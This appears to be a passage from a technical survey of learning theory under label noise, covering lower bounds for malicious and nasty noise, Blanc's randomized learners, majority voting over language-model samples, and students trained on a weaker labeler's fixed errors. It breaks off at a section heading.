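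Sloan proved that this adversary does no more harm than random noise at rate η. Suppose every label picked by chance were flipped, as under random noise, and the target concept then disagreed with fewer labels than any bad hypothesis. The adversary's only other option is to leave some of those labels correct. Each label it leaves correct removes exactly one of the target concept's disagreements and at most one of any other hypothesis's, so the target concept still disagrees with fewer labels than any bad hypothesis. Any sample size that makes this likely under random noise is therefore enough here too, including the 21,900 examples calculated earlier for a million hypotheses, 1% error and η = 0.3.

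*Classification Under Misspecification* (Chen, Koehler and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the model with crowdsourcing. An agency assigns labeling work at random, and some of the workers are prejudiced or dishonest. Suppose the correct cutoff is 0.5, but 30% of readings go to workers who all use 0.6. Because the assignment is random, labels between 0.5 and 0.6 are wrong only 30% of the time. The correct cutoff disagrees with 3% of all labels and the workers' cutoff with 7%, so the student learns 0.5. If the same workers labeled everything, the student would learn 0.6.

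Chen and colleagues note that this adversary matches Massart noise exactly only if it decides each label without looking at the other examples. Sloan's proof also covers an adversary that does look, because it compares the counts within a single sample, but the examples the adversary may relabel must be chosen at random. Sloan also claimed that ERM would still work if the adversary chose which η fraction of the labels to change. This is wrong, because such an adversary is label-only nasty noise, which can produce the same labels as a labeler with a misplaced cutoff.

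All these results assume the student can carry out ERM. *Near-Optimal Statistical Query Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021) gives strong evidence that efficient algorithms cannot do as well, even for linear separators.

### What the condition demands of a labeler

The correct label must be more likely than the wrong one on every input, not just on average. Suppose a labeler answers at random on readings between 0.5 and 0.6, which make up 10% of the data, and is always right elsewhere. Its labels look the same whether the correct cutoff is 0.5 or 0.6. Jabbari and colleagues prove that when noise makes two concepts indistinguishable, no amount of data can guarantee a true error below half the probability that they differ, which is 5% here.

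If the labeler is wrong 60% of the time in that range, its average error is only 6%, but the factor 1 − 2η(x) is negative for those inputs. The correct cutoff then disagrees with 6% of the labels, and the cutoff of 0.6 disagrees with 4%. With enough data, ERM selects 0.6. The student is then worse than its labeler, because it is wrong on every input in that range, which is 10% of all inputs.

The errors must also be drawn independently for each example. Suppose a labeler is unsure whether readings between 0.5 and 0.6 count as positive, so it makes one random choice, with a 40% chance of being wrong, and applies it to every reading in that range. Before the choice is made, each label in the range has a 40% chance of being wrong, as Massart noise permits. But the labels there are either all right or all wrong, so a student has a 40% chance of learning the wrong cutoff however many it collects.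 A trained model that always gives the same answer to the same input has a similar problem. Chance during training may have influenced where it errs, but afterwards all its labels come from one fixed function.

### Many inaccurate raters and one consistent model

Suppose each member of a large crowd has a 40% chance of being wrong on every input, independently of the others. A single model is wrong on only 5% of inputs, but always the same ones. The model's average error is one eighth of a crowd member's.

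A majority vote among several raters can still correct the crowd's errors. If the raters' average error rate is 40%, the majority is wrong 35% of the time with three raters, 15% with 25, and about 2% with 101. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) bounds the error of a vote among n randomly chosen raters by 2e^(−n(1−2η)²/2), where η is their average error rate. The bound guarantees an error below 1% with 265 raters, but a direct calculation shows that about 135 are enough.

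The student does not need the votes. For a million hypotheses and 1% true error, the direct-comparison formula requires 84,900 inputs with one crowd label each. With votes of 135 raters per input, it requires only about 4,400 inputs but about 595,000 labels. It is more efficient to label new inputs than to collect votes on the same ones, because ERM already pools the labels of different inputs. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* also advises against relying on votes for a whole data set. Its algorithm collects votes on a small set of inputs and then uses that set to test the workers' error rates.

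Massart noise does not cover the single model or the labeler with the misplaced cutoff. Asking the model to label an input again does not help. *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021) points out that labels in the standard PAC model are *persistent*, meaning the same input always gets the same label.

The student may still overcome persistent errors that no cutoff can reproduce, such as isolated mislabeled readings outnumbered by correctly labeled neighbors. It will copy errors that fill the range from 0.5 to 0.55. Massart's condition cannot distinguish these cases because it limits the error rate at each input separately. Guarantees for a student trained on fixed errors require a different analysis.

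### Asking one model many times

Language models usually sample their words at random, so the same question can get different answers. *Self-consistency* means sampling several answers and keeping the most common one. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) uses the law of large numbers to prove that, as the number of samples grows, the probability that the correct answer gets more votes than a given wrong answer approaches 1 if the correct answer is the more likely of the two, and 0 if it is the less likely. *Sample Complexity and Representation Ability of Test-time Scaling Paradigms* (2025) shows that if the correct answer is more probable than the runner-up by Δ, 2 ln(1/δ)/Δ² samples are enough to find it with probability at least 1 − δ. With two labels, Δ is 1 − 2η(x), so the number of samples needed for each input depends on this margin in the same way as the number of examples the student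 needs under Massart noise.

With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes. A correct answer with probability 30% beats ten wrong answers with 7% each, but loses if the wrong samples all agree. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) therefore describes plurality voting as a mode amplifier, which exponentially reduces the effect of random sampling but does not reduce systematic bias.

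Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often this matters for two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. A vote among 64 samples was less likely to be correct than a single sample on 56.6% of questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, so a wrong answer was often the most likely one on this hard test. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained far more than most others lost. Agreement among the samples was not a reliable sign that a question was safe to vote on. Where the samples agreed most, the winning answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama.

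More capable labelers make fewer errors, but the errors that remain may be more consistent. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models with and without a mode in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. On 500 mathematics problems, two wrong answers by the smaller model to the same problem matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it. The rate rose in all ten combinations of model and test. With reasoning, the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right also fell by an average factor of 2.7, and voting remained about as useful as before on the mathematics problems. The evidence covers only two models from one family, but it shows that a labeler can become more accurate while its errors look less like independent noise.

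Voting on the labels before training can harm the student even when it makes the labels more accurate on average. Suppose that raters are wrong 60% of the time on a hard tenth of inputs and 10% of the time elsewhere, and that the only serious alternative to the target concept differs from it on that tenth and on another 5% of inputs. With single labels, the hard tenth adds 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 points to the target concept's measured error relative to the alternative's, and the other 5% subtracts 0.05 × 0.8 = 4 points, so ERM selects the target concept. Majority votes among 101 raters reduce the average label error from 15% to just under 10%, but they make the labels on the hard tenth wrong 98% of the time. The hard tenth then adds 9.6 points and the other 5% subtracts only 5, so ERM selects the alternative.

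## Proofs of the lowest error possible against an adversary

Under random or Massart noise, a student with unlimited computing time can bring its true error arbitrarily close to zero by collecting more labels. Under malicious or nasty noise, the error cannot fall below a level that depends on η, however much data or computing time the student has. The proofs of these limits all use the idea that if an adversary can make two different target concepts produce the same data, the student cannot tell which one is correct, and any answer it gives will be at least partly wrong for one of them.

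### The limit for malicious noise

In what Kearns and Li call the *method of induced distributions*, we choose an input distribution and an adversary strategy for each of two target concepts so that the corrupted examples have the same distribution in both cases.

Two inputs are enough. Suppose the testing machine reports only the readings 0.2 and 0.55, and the correct cutoff is either 0.5 or 0.6. Both cutoffs make 0.2 negative, but they disagree about 0.55. Let p be the probability of a reading of 0.55. Whenever chance allows the adversary to replace an example, it puts in a reading of 0.55 with the wrong label. Each example in the sample is then one of three things:

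- a reading of 0.55 with the correct label, with probability (1 − η)p;
- a reading of 0.55 with the wrong label, with probability η;
- a reading of 0.2 with the correct label, with probability (1 − η)(1 − p).

Correct and wrong labels at 0.55 are equally common if (1 − η)p = η, which means p = η/(1 − η). The data is then the same whichever cutoff is correct. With η = 0.1, p is 1/9, and a sample of 1,000 examples has about 800 readings of 0.2 labeled negative, 100 readings of 0.55 labeled positive and 100 readings of 0.55 labeled negative.

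A deterministic student has to give 0.55 a single label. If that label is wrong, its true error is p, so the student cannot guarantee a true error below

η/(1 − η),

which is 11.1% here. Choosing the label by tossing a coin once does not help a student that must succeed with probability 1 − δ, because the coin picks the wrong label half the time. Knowing the input distribution does not help either, since it is the same in both cases.

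Kearns and Li state the result the other way around. They fix the error ε that the student must achieve and ask how much noise it can tolerate. Solving ε = η/(1 − η) for η shows that the noise rate must be below

ε/(1 + ε).

For a true error of 10%, that rate is 9.1%. An adversary with a higher rate can use the same strategy by sometimes supplying a correct example instead of a wrong one.

Their own construction is slightly more elaborate because their student draws positive and negative examples from separate sources and must be accurate on both kinds. It uses four inputs, one of which is positive under both concepts and another negative under both. Of the other two, u and w, one concept makes only u positive and the other only w. If u is positive, the adversary replaces some positive examples with w and some negative ones with u. If w is positive, it does the reverse. At η = ε/(1 + ε),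 each source looks the same under either concept.

ERM reaches this limit. In a sample of n examples, the target concept disagrees only with corrupted labels, of which there are about ηn at most. ERM's hypothesis disagrees with no more labels than the target does. Even if all its disagreements fall on clean examples, it is wrong on at most about ηn of the (1 − η)n clean examples, a fraction of η/(1 − η). The examples that stayed clean were selected at random, so they are a fair sample of the input distribution. With enough of them, the hypothesis has about the same error on fresh inputs.

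Learning takes a lot of data when the noise rate is close to the limit of ε/(1 + ε). *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues, 1999) proves that a student needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, up to logarithmic factors. The d is the VC dimension, and Δ is the gap between the noise rate and the limit. For ε = 0.1, raising the noise rate from 8% to 9% increases ε/Δ² from about 840 to 121,000.

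### The limit for nasty noise

A nasty adversary chooses which examples to corrupt, and this raises the lowest possible error for deterministic hypotheses to 2η. Bshouty and colleagues proved this, and Blanc retells their argument. It uses two concepts that differ only on one input, which has probability 2η.

Suppose readings of 0.55 now make up 20% of inputs and η is again 0.1. The adversary reverses the label of each reading of 0.55 in the clean sample with probability 1/2. It therefore corrupts each example with probability 2η × 1/2 = η, as the model allows. Each label at 0.55 is then equally likely to be positive or negative, whichever cutoff is correct. A deterministic student that picks the wrong label for 0.55 has a true error of 2η, or 20%.

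The sample is the same as before, with about 800 negative readings of 0.2 and 100 positive and 100 negative readings of 0.55, but the nasty adversary produces it differently. The malicious adversary started with fewer readings of 0.55 and had to add wrongly labeled ones until they equaled the correct ones in number. Most of the examples it replaced were readings of 0.2, and removing those did not help it. When the nasty adversary reverses a label at 0.55, it removes a correct label and adds a wrong one, so it can hide the correct label of a more common input with the same number of corruptions.

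This attack changes no inputs, so the 2η limit also applies to label-only nasty noise, even if the student knows the input distribution.

ERM reaches this limit too. Its hypothesis disagrees with at most about ηn labels in the corrupted sample. Restoring the original examples changes at most about ηn of them, so the hypothesis is wrong on at most about 2ηn examples in the clean sample. The clean sample came from the true input distribution, so with enough data the true error is close to 2η or lower. Bshouty and colleagues showed that a polynomial number of examples is enough for any class of finite VC dimension and any target error above 2η.

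### Why the limits depend on deterministic hypotheses

Both lower bounds require the student to commit to one label at 0.55. A randomized hypothesis that predicts positive there half the time cuts the error in half, to 5.6% under malicious noise and 10% under nasty noise.

No hypothesis does better on these two examples. If the input 0.55 has probability p and the student answers positive on it with probability q, its true error is p(1 − q) for one cutoff and pq for the other. These errors add up to p, so the larger is at least p/2. The same constructions therefore give lower bounds of η/(2(1 − η)) and η for randomized hypotheses. Kearns and Li remark that all their results also hold for randomized hypotheses, but their malicious limit does not, because answering at random on the disputed inputs halves the error.

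Blanc finds the older bounds unsatisfactory for this reason. The adversary may produce labels at random, while the student has to answer with a fixed rule. He also shows that heavy inputs are the only obstacle to a better deterministic hypothesis. If no input is heavy, the student can toss the coin once for each input and keep the result as its permanent answer. Lucky and unlucky tosses then nearly cancel out over the many inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ this adds at most

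√(p_max ln(1/δ)/2)

to the true error, where p_max is the highest probability of any single input. If no input is more common than one in a million and δ = 0.05, the extra error is at most 0.12 percentage points. Blanc proves a bound of the same form, up to a constant, for a faster method that stores a short random seed instead of a separate coin toss for every input. The higher deterministic limits therefore matter for data with a few very common inputs, such as rounded test results, and much less for photographs or long texts, which rarely repeat exactly.

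With only two inputs, the student's task looks easier than it is, because the student can see where to guess at random. Guessing at random on every input would give an error of 50%. The hard part is finding one hypothesis that randomizes its predictions on the right inputs, and with the right probabilities, for every concept that could be the target.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues made the first progress on this for malicious noise. They approached the lower bound of η/(2(1 − η)), but only with a sample larger than the set of possible inputs, so that the student could memorize labels. With a sample proportional to the VC dimension, they reached an error of 6/7 of the deterministic limit, or 9.5% at η = 0.1. The method required solving a hard combinatorial problem, and they left open whether a sample of reasonable size could close the gap to the lower bound. In April 2026, Blanc proved that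 it can, and also found the exact limits for nasty and label-only nasty noise.

### A learner that reaches the malicious limit

Blanc's learner looks for a randomized hypothesis that satisfies one inequality for every concept c in the class:

student's expected disagreements on examples that c fits ≤ ½ × number of examples that c does not fit.

A concept c "fits" an example if it agrees with the label in the sample. The student does not know the target concept, but the inequality holds for every concept in the class, including the target. The target fits all the clean examples and fails to fit at most ηn others. The student therefore expects to be wrong on at most ηn/2 of the (1 − η)n clean examples, a fraction of η/(2(1 − η)), which equals the lower bound.

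Blanc writes the condition as a *linear loss*. Let labels be +1 and −1, and let h̄(x) be the student's average label at x. For a concept c and an example (x, y), the loss is

c(x)y × (2 − h̄(x)y) − h̄(x)y.

If c fits the example, then c(x)y = 1 and the loss is 2 − 2h̄(x)y, which is four times the probability that the student disagrees with y. If c does not fit the example, the loss is −2 whatever the student predicts. The average loss is therefore zero or less exactly when the inequality above holds.

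It remains to show that a single hypothesis has a loss of at most zero for every concept. Because the loss is linear in h̄, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that such a hypothesis exists if, for every probability mixture of concepts, some hypothesis has an average loss of at most zero. This condition is easier to prove because the student can choose a different hypothesis for each mixture.

Take one input, and suppose that a share s of the mixture labels it positive and the student answers positive with probability q. If the label in the sample is positive, the student needs s(1 − q) ≤ (1 − s)/2. If it is negative, the student needs (1 − s)q ≤ s/2. Both hold if

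(3s − 1)/(2s) ≤ q ≤ s/(2(1 − s)).

If the mixture is evenly divided, q must be exactly one half. If 60% of the mixture is positive, q must be between 0.67 and 0.75. Following one concept drawn at random from the mixture gives 0.6, which is too low, and always following the majority gives 1, which is too high.

In Blanc's solution, the student goes with the majority vote of seven concepts drawn at random from the mixture with probability 16/19, and otherwise follows a single random concept. In the 60% case, it answers positive with probability 0.69. Near an even split, q must rise exactly twice as fast as s. With a vote of five it rises only 1.875 times as fast, and with a vote of seven about 2.19 times as fast, so the student occasionally follows a single concept to bring the rate down to 2.

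A student that set q separately for every input would be memorizing the sample. Majorities of seven concepts have a VC dimension at most a constant factor larger than that of the original class, so a low loss on the sample carries over to fresh inputs. Up to a constant factor, d/ε² examples bring the error within ε of the limit. If the student accepts a factor of 0.51 instead of 0.5, the number falls to about d/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

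The student can also find a suitable mixture without searching all of them. It starts with any concept, builds the hypothesis described above, and calls an ERM oracle on suitably weighted examples to find the concept with the highest loss. If that loss is small enough, the student stops. Otherwise it adds the concept to the mixture and repeats. Blanc proves that this takes on the order of 1/ε rounds by showing that it is a form of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard convex optimization method from 1956.

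### Why unknown inputs raise the nasty limit to 3η/2

The same learner works under nasty noise, but its guarantee is weaker. It is still wrong on at most ηn/2 of the examples that the adversary left alone, and it may also be wrong on all ηn examples that the adversary chose to remove. Its error on the clean sample is therefore at most 3η/2, compared with ERM's guarantee of 2η.

Blanc proves that no student can do better in general without knowing the input distribution. Suppose the inputs are 803 result codes from a laboratory, the class allows any labeling of them, and η = 0.1. Code A makes up 9.9% of inputs. Code B, which the adversary's side picks at random from the other 802, makes up 10%. Each of the remaining 801 codes makes up 0.1%.

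The adversary takes all the correctly labeled examples of code B, which are 10% of the sample. It turns nearly all of them into examples of code A with the wrong label. It turns the remaining 0.1% of the sample into examples of code B, also with the wrong label. The student then sees the following:

- Code A makes up 19.8% of the sample, and half its labels are positive.
- Each of the other 802 codes makes up 0.1% of the sample and always has the same label.

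The student can detect that code A's labels are worthless, so it guesses at random there, which adds 9.9%/2 = 4.95% to its error. It cannot detect that code B was once common or that its few remaining labels are wrong. The labels of the other 801 codes are correct, and those codes make up 80.1% of inputs, so the student does better to accept the labels of all 802 than to distrust them all. It is then wrong on code B, which adds 10%. The total error is 14.95%, close to 3η/2.

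The shortfall shrinks as the number of codes grows. For a class of VC dimension d, the lower bound is 3η/2 minus a term of order 1/d, for η up to about one third. When η reaches that value, a student that guesses at random does equally well. For thresholds, whose VC dimension is 1, the argument does not rule out a true limit below 3η/2.

The result also answers a question from Blanc and colleagues. They had shown how to turn a learner with error τ under malicious noise into one with error of about τ(1 − η) + η under nasty noise, when the input distribution is unknown. They asked whether the error under nasty noise could be lower. With τ = η/(2(1 − η)), their formula gives 3η/2, so the error cannot be lower in general.

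### The gain from trusted unlabeled inputs

A student that knows how common each code should be would notice the attack. Code B should make up 10% of the sample but makes up only 0.1%, so the adversary must have used nearly its whole budget there. The few remaining labels for code B may be correct ones that survived or wrong ones that the adversary planted. The student still cannot tell which label is correct for either A or B, but it can toss a coin for both, which lowers its error to 4.95% + 5% = 9.95%, just below η.

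Blanc proves that η is the lowest error possible in general when the student knows the input distribution. For each concept c, his learner estimates how many examples the adversary must have corrupted if c were the target. Counting the labels that contradict c is not enough on its own, because an adversary can hide the correct cutoff without creating any contradictory labels if it replaces every reading between 0.5 and 0.6 with correctly labeled ones from elsewhere. A student who knows the distribution can still detect this change, since the share of readings outside that range has risen from 90% to 100%.

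The learner combines both kinds of evidence. For a set of inputs F, it calculates

(fraction of the sample that contradicts c or lies in F) − (true probability of F).

If c is the target and the sample is clean, no example contradicts c and F appears about as often as it should, so the result is close to zero. Each corrupted example can raise it by at most 1/n, so the result is a lower bound on the fraction of corrupted examples, up to sampling error. The learner uses the highest value over a limited family of sets F as the bound for c. Blanc then uses the minimax theorem again to show that a single hypothesis disagrees with each concept c by at most the bound for c plus a small allowance. For the actual target, the bound cannot exceed η by much, so the student's true error cannot either.

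The student can use a separate sample of unlabeled inputs instead of a formula for the input distribution, provided the adversary has not tampered with the sample. A hospital, for instance, could use readings straight from its own machine, even if nobody knows the correct diagnoses. Blanc's learner needs d/ε² labeled examples and d/ε⁴ unlabeled inputs, ignoring constants and logarithms. With d = 10 and ε = 0.05, these come to 4,000 and 1.6 million. The unlabeled inputs lower the best achievable error from 15% to 10% at η = 0.1. No efficient version of the learner is known, even with an ERM oracle, and Blanc leaves finding one as an open problem.

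### The limit for label-only nasty noise

If the adversary can change only labels, the inputs in the sample are already trustworthy, and the limit is again η. The learner is simpler too. It looks for a hypothesis that satisfies, for every concept c,

disagreement between the student and c ≤ disagreement between the labels and c.

The student's hypothesis agrees with every concept at least as well as the labels do, up to a small error. The labels disagree with the target concept on at most about an η fraction of the sample, so the student does too. Such a hypothesis exists because, for any mixture of concepts, the mixture's majority vote agrees with it on average at least as well as any other set of labels, including those in the sample. The minimax theorem then gives a single hypothesis that works for every concept.

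Blanc approximates the full majority vote by a vote among about 1/ε² concepts. Reaching error η + ε takes about d/ε⁴ examples, up to logarithmic factors, and on the order of 1/ε² calls to the ERM oracle. For error 1.01η + ε, about d/ε examples are enough. He also notes that the condition is equivalent to *multiaccuracy*, which researchers in algorithmic fairness had introduced for another purpose. A multiaccurate predictor's errors are nearly uncorrelated with every function in a given class, so its predictions cannot be systematically too high or too low for any group the class describes.

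The student has to combine concepts by voting, because choosing one from the class at random is not enough. Suppose there are ten equally common inputs, each concept in the class, including the target, makes exactly one of them positive, and the labeler marks them all negative. The labeler is wrong on 10% of inputs. A proper learner, which must return a concept from the class, has to guess which input is positive. A wrong guess gives an error of 20%, because it mislabels both the chosen input and the truly positive one, so a uniform guess has an average error of 18%. The majority vote of any three different concepts makes every input negative, and its error is only 10%, but a proper learner could not return it because it is outside the class.

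### The limits compared

The table gives the lowest error that a student with unlimited data and computing time can guarantee at η = 0.10.

| Noise model | Deterministic hypothesis | Randomized hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Massart noise | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) = 11.1% | η/(2(1 − η)) = 5.6% |
| Label-only nasty noise | 2η = 20% | η = 10% |
| Nasty noise, known input distribution | 2η = 20% | η = 10% |
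| Nasty noise, unknown input distribution | 2η = 20% | 3η/2 = 15% |

The limit for Massart noise is zero because the adversary cannot balance the labels on any input.

Malicious noise is the only adversarial model in the table in which the student can guarantee a true error below the corruption rate η. The randomized limit, η/(2(1 − η)), is below η whenever η is below one half, and is only slightly more than half of η at low noise rates. Even the 1999 learner, with its factor of 6/7, guarantees an error below η when η is below 1/7 (about 14%). A deterministic student cannot guarantee an error below η at any noise rate, because its limit, η/(1 − η), is always above η.

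In the nasty models, no student can guarantee an error below η. This is a worst-case bound, and a student may do much better if the errors in its data are not the ones an adversary would have chosen.

ERM reaches every deterministic limit in the table, so a student that uses it does not need to know what kind of noise it faces. With randomized hypotheses, this is no longer possible. Suppose a sample contains 700 negative readings of 0.2, 200 positive readings of 0.55 and 100 negative ones. There are two ways it could have arisen:

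- *Malicious noise at η = 0.1, with a correct cutoff of 0.5.* The adversary added the 100 negative readings of 0.55. That reading really makes up 200/900 = 22.2% of inputs, and to reach the limit of 5.6%, the student must answer positive there at least 75% of the time.
- *Label-only nasty noise at η = 0.2, with a correct cutoff of 0.6.* The adversary reversed 200 of the 300 labels at 0.55. That reading makes up 30% of inputs, and to reach the limit of 20%, the student must answer positive there at most 67% of the time.

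No answer meets both requirements, so a student cannot be optimal for both when the type of noise and its rate are unknown. Blanc's malicious learner is a reasonable compromise because its error is at most about 3η/2 under nasty and label-only nasty noise, which is better than ERM's guarantee of 2η.

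## What the adversarial limits say about a labeler with fixed errors

A trained classifier always gives the same label to the same input, and so does a language model that always outputs its most probable answer. Their errors are therefore fixed, unlike those of independent raters.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that the usual noise models do not describe a weaker model used as a labeler. The labeler gets some inputs wrong every time, without any outside process corrupting its labels. One of their examples is a labeler that marks a text positive if it contains the word "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible." It will always mark a review that begins "an incredible waste of money" as positive.

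A fixed labeler's flip probability η(x) is 1 on the inputs it gets wrong and 0 on all others, so Massart noise covers it only if it makes no mistakes. Class-dependent noise has a single flip rate for all inputs with the same correct label, so it covers a fixed labeler only if, within each class, the labeler is always right or always wrong.

The argument assumes that the student and the labeler get the same inputs. In Blum and Mitchell's co-training, the labeler is also a fixed rule, but its errors act as random noise for the student because the two use different views of each web page. When the student and the labeler share the same inputs, the errors may not act as random noise.

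### A special case of label-only corruption

A labeler with fixed errors mislabels a fraction η of the inputs without changing the inputs themselves. This is agnostic noise, where η is the labeler's true error and we measure the student's error against the target concept.

The adversary in label-only nasty noise sees the sample before choosing its errors, while the adversary in agnostic noise must commit to them in advance. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) proves that this advantage disappears if the student has enough data. The student draws a much larger sample than it needs and trains on a random part of it. The adversary does not know which examples the student will use, so it gains little by tailoring the errors to the sample. If n examples are enough against an adversary that commits in advance, a sample on the order of n⁴ is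 enough against one that sees the sample first, apart from a factor that depends on how much extra risk of failure the student accepts.

Any guarantee against label-only nasty noise also covers a fixed labeler, so Blanc's randomized learner can bring the true error close to η. The limits need a separate proof for fixed labelers, because the adversary in the earlier proofs labeled the same reading positive in some examples and negative in others, which a fixed labeler cannot do.

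A student can also usefully memorize fixed labels, unlike random ones. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that Ben-David and Urner introduced in 2014, in which the labels come from a fixed function that may lie outside the concept class. If any two concepts in the class differ on at most K inputs, the number of examples needed to come within ε of the lowest label disagreement in the class grows with K^(1/3)/ε, compared with 1/ε² in the general bound. The algorithm combines ERM with memorized labels. However, this line of work treats the labeling function as the truth, so memorizing the labeler's mistakes counts as success. The theorem therefore doesn't bound the data a student needs to become more accurate than its labeler.

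### Two targets behind the same labels

Suppose two concepts, c₁ and c₂, differ on a 2η share of inputs, and let A and B be equal halves of that share. The labeler agrees with c₁ on A, with c₂ on B, and with both everywhere else.

If c₁ is the target, the labeler is wrong exactly on B. If c₂ is the target, it is wrong exactly on A. Its true error is η either way, and its labels are the same, so the student returns the same hypothesis h in both cases. On every input in A or B the two concepts give opposite answers, so h is wrong about one of them. Therefore

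true error of h if c₁ is the target + true error of h if c₂ is the target ≥ 2η,

and at least one of the two errors is η or more. The same holds for a randomized hypothesis, because on each disputed input its probabilities of being wrong in the two cases add up to 1. No student can guarantee a true error below η, however many labels it has.

Suppose η = 0.10, the correct cutoff for the medical test is either 0.5 or 0.7, and the labeler uses 0.6. The labeler is wrong on readings from 0.5 to 0.6 in the first case and from 0.6 to 0.7 in the second. A student that copies the labeler has a true error of 10% in both cases. A student that lowers the cutoff to 0.57 has a true error of 7% if the correct cutoff is 0.5, but 13% if it is 0.7.

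If the two cutoffs are equally likely beforehand, the student's error averaged over the two is also at least 10%. To beat the labeler on average, the student needs information besides the labels that favors one cutoff.

ERM over all possible cutoffs returns 0.6, the labeler's own cutoff. With a smaller class it can do worse. If the class contains only 0.5 and 0.7, each disagrees with 10% of the labels, and the student has a true error of 20% if it breaks the tie the wrong way. If the class contains only 0.5 and 0.699, they disagree with 10% and 9.9% of the labels respectively, so with enough data ERM selects 0.699. If the correct cutoff is 0.5, the student's true error is then 19.9%, almost twice the labeler's and close to ERM's general limit of 2η.

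A fixed labeler removes one of the earlier limits. The 2η limit for deterministic hypotheses relied on an adversary that made half the labels at one common reading wrong. A fixed labeler always gives that reading the same label. If the reading makes up 20% of inputs and its label is wrong, the labeler's error is at least 20%, whereas the adversary needed to corrupt only 10% of the labels. The student can therefore keep the labeler's answers on common inputs and use Blanc's learner on the rest, where it can toss a coin once for each input and keep the result while adding almost no error. The resulting deterministic hypothesis has a true error of at most about η. Plain ERM cannot do this, because it has to return a concept from the class.

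### When the limit does not bind

The proof requires a second concept that fits the labels about as well as the target does. Whether one exists depends on the concept class and on where the labeler's errors fall.

Suppose the student has unlimited labels and knows that the labeler's error is at most η. The target must then be one of the concepts that disagree with the labels on at most an η share of inputs. Call these concepts the *candidates*, and let D be the largest share of inputs on which any two of them differ. The lowest true error the student can guarantee is

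- at least D/2, because the two candidates that are furthest apart could each be the target, and the student's errors against them add up to at least D;
- at most D, because the student can return any candidate;
- at most η, because the student can copy the labeler.

Any two candidates differ on at most a 2η share of inputs, since each disagrees with the labels on at most an η share. If all the concepts in the class are more than 2η apart, the target is the only candidate, and ERM finds it with enough data.

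Thresholds can be arbitrarily close together, so the outcome for them depends on the labeler. The table compares three fixed labelers, each wrong on 10% of readings. The correct cutoff is 0.5.

| Where the labeler is wrong | Candidate cutoffs | Lowest error the student can guarantee | ERM's true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All readings from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 10% | 10% |
| All readings from 0.5 to 0.55, and another 5% spread evenly over the rest | 0.5 to 0.606 | 5.3% | 5% |
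| 10% spread evenly over all readings | 0.5 only | 0 | 0 |

The labeler in the last row might be wrong whenever the third decimal of the reading is a 7. Its errors are as permanent as those in the first row, but the student repeats none of them, because moving the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.52 would fit the 2 wrongly labeled thousandths in between and misfit the 18 correctly labeled ones. In the middle row, the student avoids the scattered errors but repeats the concentrated ones, so its error rate is half the labeler's.

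The guarantees in the third column assume that the student is given the labeler's exact error rate. If it is given only an upper bound of 12%, the candidates in the last row range from 0.475 to 0.525, and the best guarantee is 2.5%. ERM does not use the rate, so it still returns 0.5.

Enlarging the concept class can only add candidate functions. If the class contains every possible function and no single input is very common, the target always has a rival that agrees with the labeler wherever the labeler is wrong and disagrees with it on an equally large set of inputs where it is right. The student then cannot guarantee an error below η. Large neural networks come close to this case because, as Ben-David and colleagues point out, they can fit completely random training labels. Their concept class alone therefore cannot explain how they could beat a labeler. An explanation must also cover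 which function training selects from the many that fit the labels.

Lang and colleagues illustrate this with the labeler that looks for "incredible" and "horrible." A student that assigns a weight to each word can put all its weight on those two words. It then matches every label, including the wrong ones, and can only guess on texts that contain neither word. A student built on SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents a sentence's meaning as a list of numbers, learns from the same labels but is more accurate than they are. Lang and colleagues' error bound accordingly depends on how consistently the student treats similar inputs.

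### Parity functions

The concepts in the class of parity functions are far apart. Each function is positive when an odd number of the attributes in a particular subset are present. Suppose there are n attributes and all 2ⁿ combinations are equally likely.

Any two distinct parity functions differ on exactly half of all inputs. At least one attribute belongs to one function's subset but not the other's, and we can pair each input with the one that differs from it only in that attribute. Switching the attribute changes the answer of one function and not the other, so the two functions agree on one input in each pair and disagree on the other.

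Suppose a fixed labeler is wrong on 24% of inputs, and an adversary has chosen those inputs to do as much damage as possible. The target, a parity function, disagrees with 24% of the labels. Every other parity function differs from the target on 50% of inputs, so it disagrees with at least 50% − 24% = 26% of the labels. The target therefore fits the labels best, and a student with enough labels recovers it exactly. With 100 attributes there are 2¹⁰⁰ parity functions, but by Hoeffding's inequality, about 362,000 labels are enough for ERM to pick the right one with 95% probability.

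When the labeler's error rate reaches one quarter, the lowest error a student can guarantee jumps from zero to 25%. Two different parity functions disagree on half of all inputs. A labeler can agree with each function on half of those inputs, which gives it a 25% error rate whichever function is correct.

Engineers have used the same gap to correct transmission errors. In 1971 the Mariner 9 probe sent pictures from Mars by encoding each 6-bit brightness value as 32 bits. These bits were, in effect, the labels that a parity function or its negation gives to 32 different inputs. Any two valid sequences differ in at least 16 places, so the receiver could correct up to 7 wrong bits out of 32, just under a quarter.

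These guarantees ignore computing time. Trying all 2¹⁰⁰ parity functions is infeasible, and faster methods are still slow: even for random errors, the algorithm in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* needs 2^(O(n/log n)) examples and steps. Arbitrary errors add less difficulty here than one might expect, because agnostic learning of parities reduces to learning them under random classification noise, a result by Feldman and colleagues cited in *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (2012).

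### Errors that mislead without an adversary

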